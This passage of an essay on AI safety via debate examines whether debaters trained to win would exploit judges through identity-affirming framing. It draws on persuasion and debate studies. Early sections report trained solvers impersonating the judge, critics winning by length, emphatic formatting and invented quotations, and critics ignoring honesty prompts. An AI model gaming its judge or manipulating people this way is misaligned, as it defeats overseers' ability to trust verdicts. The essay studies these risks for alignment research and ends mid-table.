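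Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but did not use them in this training.

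In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to impersonate the judge or the critic, and was doing so in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about as well as before, and the solver kept its accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's weakness.

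This is good news for debate, but it depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless something restricts the players. They limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. Even then, critics with the longest allowance used bold type and emphatic language, and with a deliberately weakened judge they invented quotations from the solution. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics and also found a critic that won with spurious objections.

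Instructions did little to prevent this. One version of the critic's prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and objects only to real flaws. Another told it to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, critics given either prompt rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. Training also led solvers to ignore prompts that told them to give wrong answers, and to solve the problems instead. If verdicts reward identity-affirming framing, debaters would probably learn to ignore instructions to avoid it.

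These critics argued about mathematics, where a judge has no group identity to appeal to. The experiment shows only that training can find a judge's weaknesses without anyone naming them. Whether training would find a susceptibility to identity-affirming framing depends on whether the judge has it, which is more likely if the judge is a model trained to predict human verdicts.

The weakness would also have to affect enough verdicts to influence training. Under the generous assumptions used earlier, the right frame wins about 7 more debates in 100 when the judge is a hierarchical individualist. An experiment would need about 850 debates with the frame and 850 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting the gain of 4 in 100 among mixed judges would take about 2,700 of each. Those are large numbers for human judges, but they are much easier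 to reach with a model as the judge, which Irving and colleagues expect in most debates. However, training is much noisier than an experiment that varies one thing.

### Facts or frames

Perhaps a debater trained to win would pile up facts and ignore identity. The strongest evidence for this comes from a part of the 2025 experiments that resembles debate training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and also raised the number of claims. Giving the selecting model the person's ideology and party added less than 1 point, so there was apparently little to gain from exploiting identity.

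The selected replies contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at about 0.3 points per claim accounts for roughly 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is crude because the value per claim comes from comparing different instructions, but it suggests that most of the gain came from something else, possibly better arguments or better rhetoric. Choosing among a dozen replies written under the same instruction is a much weaker search than training a model over many thousands of debates.

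Debate removes much of the advantage of making many claims, because two copies of the same model can produce claims equally fast and any word limit applies to both. When the AI in the 2026 study had to write short messages, it used about 30 words per claim, so a one-sentence frame would take up the space of about one claim.

The earlier model of a judge who discounts evidence shows when it is worth replacing a claim with a frame. Suppose that each claim makes the answer 1.2 times as likely, that the claims are independent, and that the judge starts at even odds. If he credits only a quarter of their strength (w = 0.25), ten claims bring him to 61%. If the debater replaces one claim with a frame that raises w to 0.75, the remaining nine bring him to 77%. Because the frame increases the effect of every remaining claim, raising w to just under 0.28 would be enough to break even. If the judge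 already gave the evidence its full weight, replacing a claim with a frame would only weaken the debater's case.

Debaters can use both facts and identity-affirming framing on questions tied to identity. Training would probably teach them to pack their arguments with information first, because this works on nearly all judges and requires no knowledge of them. Identity-affirming framing is more likely to emerge later, on questions where judges discount the evidence, and in training where most judges share an outlook or the debater knows who the judges are.

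The rules that make debate safer could also make framing relatively more attractive. A word limit stops a debater from winning by length, and a penalty for lying discourages invented claims, which the 2026 participants could hardly tell from true ones. A debater with a wrong answer may then have few good facts left to use, but it can still add a one-sentence frame that contains nothing false without breaking either rule.

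## Whether an opposing debater cancels the effect

Nobody in the climate, vaccine or Zika experiments pointed out to participants that a remedy or an expert's politics had no bearing on the findings. In AI debate, the judge also hears from an opponent who has an incentive to object. If the opponent can cancel the frame's effect in as few words as the debater used to add it, identity-affirming framing does no harm beyond using up a little of the word limit.

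The argument that it does serious harm has three premises and a conclusion:

- Framing changes some judges' verdicts.
- A frame works as well for a false answer as for a true one.
- An opponent cannot undo a frame with a reply that costs no more than the frame did.
- Therefore debaters win by framing as well as by being right, and verdicts drift away from the truth.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If frames helped only true answers, they would improve verdicts, and if a short reply always cancelled their effect, they would hardly matter.

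It is reasonable to believe that framing changes some judges' verdicts, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments measured ratings instead of verdicts. Presentation can also sway judges when a debater has an opponent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 369 people that rhetorical changes to one side of an AI debate moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. However, the other side's turns stayed the same, so they could not answer the changes.

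### Two debaters before one judge

The earlier model of a judge who discounts evidence had a single debater. With two, it becomes

log posterior odds of the true answer = log prior odds + w₁ × log L₁ − w₂ × log L₂ + b₁ − b₂

As before, L is the strength of the evidence, w is how much of it the judge credits, and b is a push that doesn't depend on evidence. Subscript 1 marks the true answer and subscript 2 the false one, which usually has some evidence on its side. The numbers below are also made up.

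Suppose two debaters argue over whether smoke from a factory is making people in a town ill, and the true answer is yes. The honest debater's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The opponent's evidence has a ratio of 2 in the other direction, perhaps because a town without a factory has similar rates of illness. A judge who starts at even odds and weighs both cases correctly ends at odds of 4/2 = 2, or a 67% probability, for the true answer.

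If the judge admires industry and credits only a quarter of the evidence against the factory, the odds become 4^0.25 / 2, about 0.71, so he gives the true answer 41% and votes for the false one. With one debater, the same discount left him at 59%, still favoring the true answer. Here the opponent's weak case changes the verdict because the judge counts it in full.

The honest debater could add that a local engineer sells a filter that would solve the problem. This isn't evidence that the smoke is making people ill, but it lets the judge accept that claim without condemning the factory. If this raises w₁ to 0.75, the odds become 4^0.75 / 2, about 1.41, and the judge ends up assigning a 59% probability to the true answer.

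The opponent can frame its case too, but the judge already counts its evidence in full, so there is no discount to remove. Framing helps the opponent only if it makes the judge give weak evidence more weight than it deserves, or sways him independently of the evidence. If the opponent describes the complaints as one more attack on people who make things, and the judge then gives its evidence 1.5 times its proper weight, the two frames together leave him at exactly 50%.

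Some judges dislike both answers. For example, a judge might resent regulators and also distrust the company that owns this factory. The table includes this case, and the evidence is always 4 for the true answer and 2 for the false one.

| Judge and debaters | Weight on true answer's evidence | Weight on false answer's evidence | Probability of true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed judge | 1 | 1 | 67% |
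| Dislikes the true answer, nobody frames | 0.25 | 1 | 41% |
| Dislikes the true answer, honest debater frames | 0.75 | 1 | 59% |
| Dislikes the true answer, both frame | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Dislikes both answers, nobody frames | 0.25 | 0.25 | 54% |
| Dislikes both answers, only the opponent frames | 0.25 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Dislikes both answers, both frame | 0.75 | 0.75 | 63% |

When the judge dislikes both answers, framing by both debaters brings him close to the even-handed verdict, but if only the debater arguing for the false answer uses framing, that answer wins. If the judge initially considers the answers equally likely and gives both cases the same weight, whatever that weight is, the side with better evidence wins. The weights become unequal when only one side uses framing, or when neither side's framing corrects the judge's group loyalty.

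Pushes are simpler, because an equal push in the other direction cancels them. If the opponent's frame doubles the odds of the false answer, an even-handed judge's confidence in the true answer falls from 67% to 50%. An equal push from the honest debater brings it back to 67%.

### Frames for true and false answers

Whether a frame works equally well for a false answer depends on how it works. Raising the weight on a case from 0.25 to 0.75 multiplies its odds by the square root of its evidence ratio. In the example, this doubles the odds of the true answer and multiplies those of the false answer by about 1.41. It doesn't change the odds of an answer with no evidence. A frame that removes a discount therefore helps the debater with the better evidence more, so the premise fails for frames of this kind.

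An opposing debater can cancel the effect of a frame that adds the same amount of persuasion whatever the evidence. The experiments on congenial remedies don't show whether a frame's effect depends on the evidence. In the vaccine experiment, participants found either argument more persuasive when it came from an expert whose values were close to their own. Both sides could therefore use that tactic, though the researchers assumed in their analysis that it worked equally well for both.

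The judge also has to dislike a false answer before removing a discount can help it. If the judge in the factory case disliked industry, he would discount the evidence for the false answer and end up 77% confident in the true one. A frame that raised the weight he gave that evidence to 0.75 would lower his confidence to 70%, closer to the 67% that the evidence supports, and he would still favor the true answer.

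An honest debater also has fewer frames to choose from. It can describe a remedy as promising only if it believes that, while its opponent could invent an expert who shares the judge's background. The honest debater can challenge inventions, and they are punished under the rule against lying. But the rule doesn't cover frames made entirely of true statements, and how many of those each debater can find depends on the question, not on who is right. For example, the debater arguing against the factory can truthfully mention how many local families depend on its wages.

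### What a reply costs

Under a word limit, a reply to the frame displaces evidence, just as the frame does. Suppose each debater in the factory case has ten sentences, spreads its evidence evenly over them, and faces an even-handed judge. The opponent replaces one sentence with a frame that doubles the odds of its answer, which reduces the ratio for its evidence to 2^0.9, about 1.87. If the honest debater ignores the frame, the judge's odds for the true answer are 4 / (1.87 × 2), about 1.07, which is a probability of 52%.

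If the honest debater spends one sentence on a reply, its own evidence falls to 4^0.9, about 3.48. A reply that cancels the frame completely brings the judge back to 65%. On these numbers, a reply is worth making if it removes more than a fifth of the frame's effect, measured in log odds. So an opponent can undo a frame with equal effort if a single sentence can remove most of its effect, but not if judges are unmoved by objections or if objecting makes matters worse.

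The debater who speaks last can also add a frame that the opponent has no chance to answer. Some experimenters, including Carro and colleagues (2026), have both debaters write at the same time in each round, which gives both the same chance to do this in the final round but doesn't prevent it. Cues spread through a debater's style are even harder to answer, because no single sentence contains them.

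### Answering a frame with a frame

An opponent can counter-frame by offering its own frame or by explaining the first frame's effect to the judge. Early framing experiments usually gave people only one frame, but real campaigns have at least two sides, so political scientists have also studied how people respond to two competing frames.

Sniderman and Theriault argued in 2004 that framing loses much of its power when people hear competing frames. In their experiments, people who heard only one side's frame on a question, such as whether to let an extremist group hold a rally, tended to move towards that side. People who heard both sides' frames relied on their own values. This is encouraging for democratic politics, since a person's values are a sensible basis for an opinion about policy.

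Cancellation is less encouraging for AI debate about facts. The judge in the factory case discounts the evidence because of his values, so if two opposing frames cancel, he falls back on those values, stays at 41%, and votes for the wrong answer. The vaccine experiment is consistent with this. When the experts were equally close to a participant in values, the two worldview groups were about as far apart as when they saw the same arguments without experts.

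Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that competing frames do not always cancel. A frame that people find strong tends to beat a weak one even when they hear the weak one more often, and a weak frame can backfire when people also hear a strong one. But Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength by how persuasive other people thought it was, and a persuasive frame can accompany a false answer. Answering every frame with another therefore won't be enough if the opponent's answer has a more persuasive frame, and an honest debater might do better to present evidence instead.

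Identity can also outweigh the arguments. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) compared how people formed opinions from competing arguments when the political parties were polarized and when they were closer together. When the parties were closer, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties were polarized, people tended to follow their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed. A judge in AI debate doesn't normally hear what a party thinks, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that counter-framing will work worst on the questions where identity biases judges most.

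All this research concerned opinions about policy, and none of the participants were paid or trained to find a correct answer. The effect could be smaller on a judge who is trying to be right.

### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already hold strong beliefs. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical of those views. The judges decided whether claims from a fact-checked collection were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones.

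Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single GPT-4o consultant, whose assigned answer was right half the time. Judges could question the AI systems in both formats before giving a final answer. Each format had 448 sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Format | Before | After |
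|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The gains in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, rather than with accuracy before the debate. The difference for sceptical judges could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference is larger for mainstream judges mostly because consultancy made them less accurate.

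When a mainstream judge in a consultancy session began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched to the wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptical judges. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of their debates. Part of that drop is automatic, because a consultant argues alone for the wrong answer half the time, while a debate always has someone arguing for the right one. Still, an opponent evidently protects judges from a good deal of bad persuasion.

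Whether an opposing debater protects judges from identity-affirming framing is a separate question, because the debaters seem to have hardly used it. Rahman and colleagues did not tell them what the human judges believed. Two language models labeled the persuasion tactics in the transcripts. Both found debaters citing conflicting evidence on about 67% of the claims, and they rarely found rapport-building, appeals to empathy or stories. This is reassuring about GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt and sources to cite. It is weak evidence about a debater trained to win verdicts, since critics trained that way on mathematics found weaknesses in their judge that nobody had pointed out to them. The rarity of those tactics also doesn't rule out identity-affirming framing, because a debater can propose a remedy that suits the judge's values without any warmth, empathy or storytelling.

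The sceptical judges also began only 2.2 points less accurate than the mainstream ones. If the claims had strongly engaged people's identities, the sceptics, whose general beliefs contradicted the science, should have started much further behind. Many of the claims were probably too narrow for a person's side in the argument over COVID-19 to give much guidance about the answer.

Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing adaptation when they replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o. They gave each copy a persona with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters saw the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

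If debaters could exploit the persona to argue for a false answer, accuracy should have fallen, but it was slightly higher. The difference is too small to mean much. Rahman and colleagues report no test of it, and if each figure comes from about 448 debates, chance would often produce a gap of two or three points. Both debaters saw the persona, so any advantage could have cancelled out. That would be reassuring about debates where both sides see the persona, but it would not show that framing has no effect. The judges may also not have had the biases that such framing appeals to. GPT-4o judges scored 69.8% without a persona and higher with one, which would be strange if the personas gave GPT-4o the biases of the people described.

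In 2026, Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people were likely to be mistaken rather than divided. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, including supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the human judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For instance, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never flown would tend to accept a false claim about American policy towards them. Each judge followed one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn.

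Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in this experiment, which means that debate can correct people who start out wrong. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%. This might mean that the correction extended to the general belief, but the figure was not reliably better than guessing. The debaters did not know what the judges believed, and the judges' friends would not care whether they thought Concorde existed. Evidence can correct a false belief of this kind because people gain nothing from holding it.

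Neither research team varied whether an argument carried an identity-affirming frame, so neither could measure the frame's effect or whether a reply cancels it. Measuring these would require debates on questions where judges' groups disagree, with a frame added at random to one side and an opponent free to answer it. The two experiments support the more general claim that hearing both sides helps people with mistaken beliefs, at least when debaters argue mainly from evidence.

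An opposing debater doesn't guarantee that AI judges will converge. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief before judging. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies with the false one. Both groups read the same two-sided debates and moved further apart, much as people did after reading balanced arguments about the HPV vaccine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, debate raised accuracy among copies with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. Because the beliefs were assigned, the models in both cases may simply have been following their instructions.

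### How far verdicts might drift

An identity-affirming frame can win some debates without making verdicts less accurate on average. If it helps true and false answers equally often, it will correct some verdicts and make others wrong. Verdicts drift toward false answers only if the frame helps those answers more, for example because only dishonest debaters are willing to use it.

In the worst case, the debater defending the false answer always frames it perfectly for the judge and nobody replies. If the frame moves the judge by 0.17 standard deviations, as the geoengineering story did with hierarchical individualists, and the rating decides the verdict, accuracy would fall from the 70.1% seen in the COVID-19 debates to about 64%, and from the 57.6% seen in the debates about little-known technology to about 51%.

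Honest debaters would still win more often than they lost in both cases, though barely in the second. Debate training depends on honesty being the better strategy, and a small effect threatens that only where the honest side would otherwise have a small lead. But a system that has practised on thousands of debates might find stronger frames than those psychologists wrote for their experiments, and an effect as large as the 0.65 in the Zika experiment would make honest debaters lose more often than they won in both cases.

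A modest average effect can also hide systematic errors. They would cluster on questions where the truth is unwelcome to most of the judges, and they would always favor the same side.

### Changes to the protocol

The people who run debates can make identity-affirming framing less useful to debaters. Each remedy below has drawbacks, and no experiment has tested any of them by adding identity-affirming frames to debates.

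A debater that knows nothing about the judge cannot tell which frame to use. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both kept human judges' beliefs from the debaters, so their encouraging results come from debates that already had this protection. Operators could easily do the same. But judges who ask questions may reveal their identity, and hiding it does little when most judges share an outlook.

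Hiding the judge also stops the honest debater from using a frame to remove a discount. In the factory example, the judge who dislikes the true answer stays at 41%. So this remedy prevents debaters from making a bias worse but doesn't reduce the bias the judge already had.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, which they call judge hacking, and suggest that diverse juries may reduce the risk. This reasoning applies well to identity. Suppose three judges from the same group vote independently, and a frame that suits their identity raises each judge's chance of choosing the debater who uses it from 50% to 57%. The chance that a majority chooses that debater is then about 60%, so a panel of like-minded judges is easier to sway than one judge. If one of the three comes from the opposite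 group, and the frame lowers that judge's chance to 42%, the chance of a majority is about 53%.

This calculation assumes that a frame puts off one group about as much as it pleases the other. But compared with the control story, the geoengineering story appeared to lose only 0.05 with egalitarian communitarians and gain 0.15 with hierarchical individualists. A debater might therefore find frames that please one group and leave the other indifferent, and a mixed panel would dilute the effect of those frames without cancelling it.

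The panel experiments by Carro and colleagues support voting more than discussion. Taking a majority vote of human judges after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Discussion harmed panels of AI judges that were all copies of the same model, because members tended to give in to the majority. In three-member panels of this kind, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When the panel used different models with different personas, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%.

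Carro and colleagues did not test the best combination, voting by diverse AI panels. Weighting votes by confidence also looks risky on questions tied to identity. Druckman and colleagues found that polarization made people more confident in their opinions while basing them less on the arguments, and weighting by confidence would give these people more influence.

Operators could hold one debate about whether the smoke is making people ill and another about what to do, and forbid any mention of remedies in the first. Debaters could then no longer pair a finding with a remedy the judge likes, which is the form of the tactic with the most experimental support, or with one the judge hates. They could still use messengers and moral vocabulary matched to the judge. If Kahan is right that people supply the unwelcome remedy themselves, the judge may think of it anyway. A strict ban would also sometimes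 exclude evidence, as with the farmers whose fences brought the fish back.

A separate model could instead rewrite each argument in neutral language before the judge reads it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two studies in which AI rewrote partisan news articles this way. The changes in the first study had no effect on readers. More substantial changes in the second made readers see the articles as less biased and become more open to considering their perspective, with little sign that readers on an article's own side resented the neutral version. Language models simulating readers overestimated how much the rewriting would help, so developers should test such a filter on people. Being more open to a perspective also doesn't necessarily make readers judge it more accurately, and a filter could remove useful information. For example, the fact that a study's author raises cattle is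 a small piece of evidence about whether to trust the study.

The opponent can point out the frame by telling the judge that the filter on sale in town has nothing to do with whether the smoke is harmful. This objection is true and takes one sentence, and the judge can check it by imagining the argument without the filter. Operators could allow each debater a few short objections outside the word limit, so that making them takes less space from other arguments.

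A judge who sees that the frame is irrelevant may still be influenced by it, and the objection repeats the association in order to reject it. Either debater can also object, including the one defending the false answer. In the factory example, the honest debater wins because of the frame. The opponent can truthfully call it an irrelevant appeal to the judge's sympathies, and if the judge then discounts the evidence as he did before, he returns to 41% and the false answer wins. A better objection would tell the judge to set aside both the frame and his dislike of the conclusion, then ask what someone who cared nothing about factories would make of the medical records. Only the debater with the better evidence should want the judge to answer that question.

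## When an honest debater may use identity-affirming framing

In the factory debate, the honest debater loses if it refuses to frame its evidence. The judge, who admires industry, gives the true answer a probability of 41% if the debater doesn't mention the filter and 59% if it does. The remark is true, so the rule against lying allows it, but that doesn't settle whether the debater should make it.

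The argument in favour is that the frame corrects a mistake by the judge. He discounts sound evidence because of what accepting it seems to mean about him and his group, though his feelings about industry have no bearing on whether the smoke makes people ill. The frame removes that discount without adding anything false. It therefore helps him see the truth, and an honest debater that leaves it out has let him down.

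Someone can accept that reasoning in the factory case and still doubt that it holds in general. Some judges have good reasons to discount the evidence, some true remarks mislead, and a sincere debater can be wrong. A judge may also resent the tactic when he learns of it.

### Less antagonism as the goal

Kahan and colleagues defend their use of framing on narrower grounds. They say that its purpose is to remove the hostile meanings that distort how people engage with evidence, and that researchers should measure its success by "abating antagonisms in meaning". They reject measuring success by whether a group becomes more willing to credit the evidence or whether people agree with a given conclusion. They expect that groups who consider evidence more calmly will gradually converge on sound science, but their experiment took place in one sitting and could not test that.

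A debater cannot adopt this goal as it stands, because the debater is trying to win. It could instead treat the goal as a limit on how it wins, and use a frame only if the frame would also make the judge more responsive to evidence against the debater's own answer. This would allow a frame that keeps the judge from discounting evidence that seems to threaten their identity, but not one that uses their identity as an extra reason to favor the debater's answer.

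The standard fits debate imperfectly, even as a limit. The geoengineering story brought the two worldview groups closer partly because egalitarian communitarians who read it were less impressed with the excerpt than those who read the pollution story. Kahan and colleagues count this as part of the story's success. But an honest debater who used that story to defend the excerpt before an egalitarian judge would have made the judge give a sound study less credit.

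### Separating knowledge from identity

In his later work on climate communication, Kahan recommends disentangling what people know from who they are. His climate quiz used the same principle as his reworded statement about evolution. Most items began with a phrase such as "Climate scientists believe that", and he balanced the correct answers so that people could not score well just by being alarmed about warming or sceptical of it.

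People who accepted that humans are warming the planet scored no better on this quiz than people who denied that it was warming. Scores rose with general science comprehension to about the same degree on the left and the right. A conservative Republican with an average quiz score had a 70% chance of knowing that climate scientists expect warming to flood coastal regions. Yet few conservative Republicans in the same survey said that humans are the main cause of warming.

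Kahan's model for communicators is the good high school biology teacher. Studies he cites found that students who reject evolution can learn the theory if teachers correct their misunderstandings and show how scientists compare hypotheses, without making belief the aim of the lesson. Most of those students still reject evolution afterwards.

This gives an honest debater an alternative to identity-affirming framing. It can try to detach the unwelcome meaning from its answer, rather than attach a welcome one, by saying, "You are deciding what the medical records show. Your verdict doesn't commit you to any opinion of the factory." The debater doesn't need to know the judge's group to say this, and both debaters can say it. If it works about as well as the filter, the honest debater should prefer it.

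This framing may work less well in debate, because a judge has to decide what is true. Kahan's quiz asked what scientists believe, and a person can answer that correctly while thinking the scientists are wrong. A student who understands evolution but rejects it would probably vote against it as a judge, even if the debater politely separated the science from the student's faith. Operators could instead ask judges what the evidence supports, though some judges would probably treat that as the same question.

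Kahan's quiz also shows why agreement between groups is a poor substitute for accuracy. Among people with average quiz scores, about 80% of liberal Democrats and 70% of conservative Republicans wrongly thought that climate scientists expect warming to increase skin cancer. Only about 10% of either group knew that a melting North Pole ice cap, which is already floating, would not raise sea levels. Kahan thinks that most respondents attributed anything alarming to climate scientists.

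His example from politics is more encouraging. Residents of four counties in southeast Florida were as divided over global warming as other Americans. Their local governments, which included both Republicans and Democrats, still adopted a joint climate plan with 110 actions, such as protecting hospitals and power plants from rising seas. According to Kahan, the public discussions were lively but never became a contest over which group was more enlightened. He belonged to a research team that supported the counties' work, so he is not a neutral witness. The residents also had a reason to get the facts right that a debate judge may not have, because their property and water supplies were at stake.

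### Judges with good reasons to discount

A judge may have a good reason, unrelated to protecting his identity, to give evidence less weight than the debater would like. Suppose health officials in his town once exaggerated the danger from a mill to close it. He is right to be wary when the same officials publish a study of the factory. If the debater puts him at ease by mentioning the filter, he may drop his caution and judge the evidence less well as a result.

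To the debater, this judge looks the same as one who simply dislikes the conclusion, but it can respond to both by explaining why the officials' earlier conduct doesn't affect this study, for example because a hospital in another region collected the data. That answers a judge with a sensible worry. A judge who was protecting his identity may remain unmoved, and the debater has some reason to think that the evidence isn't the obstacle only after that happens.

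Kahan gives another reason to doubt that the discount is an error. He argues that identity-protective cognition "is not a breakdown in individual reason but a form of it", because it protects a person's standing with friends. If so, an identity-affirming frame changes what the person stands to lose by accepting the evidence, rather than correcting a mistake in his reasoning.

The social benefit of discounting evidence matters less for a debate judge, who has taken on the job of picking the right answer. A discount that helps his social life is still an error in that job, so the debater can fairly ask him to set it aside. But Kahan's point suggests that scolding him for bias will achieve little, since he may be behaving sensibly from his own perspective.

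### True remarks that mislead

A debater's choice to mention the filter can create a false impression even when the remark is true. If the filter costs more than the factory earns in a year, the judge will picture an easy solution that doesn't exist. He didn't need to consider solutions to decide whether the smoke is harmful, but he now has a false belief about them, and the debater has benefited.

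Requiring debaters to present evidence with no frame would be too strict. Kahan and colleagues, who cite the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet on why frames matter, argue that scientific information always reaches people with some meaning attached. Kahan's example is a set of videos in which the advocacy group Organizing for Action reports that 97% of scientists agree about climate change and then labels a particular Republican member of Congress "radical & dangerous". Kahan thinks the videos lead viewers to hear the 97% figure as one side's insult to the other. If he is right, a debater who cites the figure in good faith is already using a hostile frame, and may need to say something friendlier to get back to neutral.

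Everyone must emphasise something, but that doesn't entitle a debater to emphasise whatever pleases the judge. The experiment most relevant to this tactic illustrates the danger. Skuce (2015) argues in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the experiment's geoengineering story misinformed its readers. The story's invented scientists called limits on emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy". The story also claimed that geoengineering would "spare consumers and businesses from the heavy economic costs" of regulation, and expressed no doubt that it would work.

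Skuce compares this with what scientists were writing. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the cost of removing carbon dioxide directly from the air, one of the two technologies pictured in the story, at $400 to $1,000 per tonne. That is far more than cutting emissions usually costs. Reflecting sunlight back into space could be much cheaper. But David Keith, a Harvard scientist who favours taking the idea seriously, calls it "a brutally ugly technical fix" and warns that misuse could endanger the world's food supply.

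Skuce also guesses that hierarchical individualists would have liked geoengineering less if they had known what it involves, including carbon prices, international control and reliance on complex climate models. He cites a Brookings poll in which people who deny global warming overwhelmingly expected that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good. So in his view nobody knew whether realistic information about geoengineering would reduce polarization, because nobody had tested it.

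A reader replied under the article that the researchers had to invent a solution, and that their result still supports the idea that people deny the problem because they hate the cure. Skuce accepted that the study had found a small effect, but complained that the researchers described it as the effect of telling people about geoengineering when they had really tested a "bogus, pain-free silver-bullet solution". Kahan and colleagues had written in their working paper that the feasibility and risks of geoengineering were open questions, and that their argument assumed only that scientists would and should investigate it. That assumption is reasonable, but the story went well beyond it. They also describe geoengineering in their abstract as a supplement to emission limits, while the scientists in the story recommend it as an alternative to stricter limits.

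Skuce's criticism does little to weaken the psychological findings, since an experiment can use fiction to find out how people react. But it does mean that an honest debater could not use the story. The debater would have to say something like "Researchers are studying ways to offset some of the warming, and the costs and dangers are uncertain", and nobody has measured whether that sentence would sway a hierarchical individualist. The vaccine experiment has a similar gap, because its experts were invented. The measured effects therefore come largely from frames that an honest debater could not copy.

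### Sincere debaters who are wrong

An honest debater can still be mistaken. Suppose the debater in the factory case sincerely argues that the smoke is harmful when it is harmless. The debater's evidence now has a ratio of 2 and its opponent's has a ratio of 4. The table uses the earlier model to show the probability the judge who admires industry gives to the smoke being harmful. The push here multiplies the odds by four and leaves his discount in place.

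| Frame used by the sincere debater | If the smoke is harmful | If the smoke is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 23% |
| Removes most of the discount | 59% | 30% |
| Adds a push | 74% | 54% |

When identity-affirming framing only stops the judge from discounting evidence that threatens his identity, it corrects the verdict if the debater is right, and the judge still rejects the false answer if the debater is wrong. Framing that also pushes the judge toward the debater's answer makes him accept whatever the debater believes, even if it is false.

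One argument for pushing anyway is that a reliable debater could do a lot of good. If the debater is right nine times in ten, and the judge always rejects its answer without the push and always accepts it with the push, then pushing cuts the judge's error rate from 90% to 10%.

The judge doesn't know which debater is reliable. If the rules allow pushes, the opponent can push too, and two equal pushes cancel, leaving the judge at 41%. An honest debater that pushes is asking the judge to trust it, but if people already knew which system to trust, they could take its answer without a debate.

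### Judges who learn of the tactic

The judge might later read the debater's notes and find the line "He admires industry, so mention the filter." He might not mind, since the filter exists and he was glad to hear of it. He might also feel that the debater had handled him instead of arguing with him. That could discredit the debater's argument, much as money from the manufacturer discredited Governor Perry's support for the HPV vaccine.

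Philosophers who write about manipulation disagree over what the judge would be complaining about. Some say that manipulation steers people by means they don't notice, so a debater that openly explained its choice of framing would not be manipulating anyone. Others say that it is manipulative to get someone to rely on considerations that shouldn't count, even if you do it openly. A person who warns you that he is about to make you feel guilty, and then does so, may still be manipulating you.

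A frame that removes a judge's discount on evidence is fairly easy to justify on the second view, because it brings him closer to weighing the evidence as he should. It is harder to justify on the first view if it works only while he is unaware of it. Such frames may usually work this way, since on the two-channel account people process cultural meaning mostly without noticing.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, combines elements of both views. It defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It also treats it as a red flag if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone about the influence, or expects that the person would be upset to learn of it. This test can give false alarms, because fair criticism also upsets people. It can also miss manipulation, since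 some people wouldn't mind learning that a debater had flattered them into a wrong verdict.

### Four tests and five cases

These objections suggest four tests for a frame, which an honest debater could apply before speaking:

- **Truth.** Is everything the frame implies true, including what the judge will naturally take from it?
- **Relevance.** Does it bear on the question, or on a mistake the judge is making about the question?
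- **Disclosure.** Would it still help if the opponent pointed it out and the debater admitted why it was there?
- **Reversal.** Would the honest side accept the same kind of frame from an opponent defending the false answer?

The table applies them to five cases. The verdicts are judgments, and some of them depend on details.

| Case | Truth | Relevance | Disclosure | Reversal |
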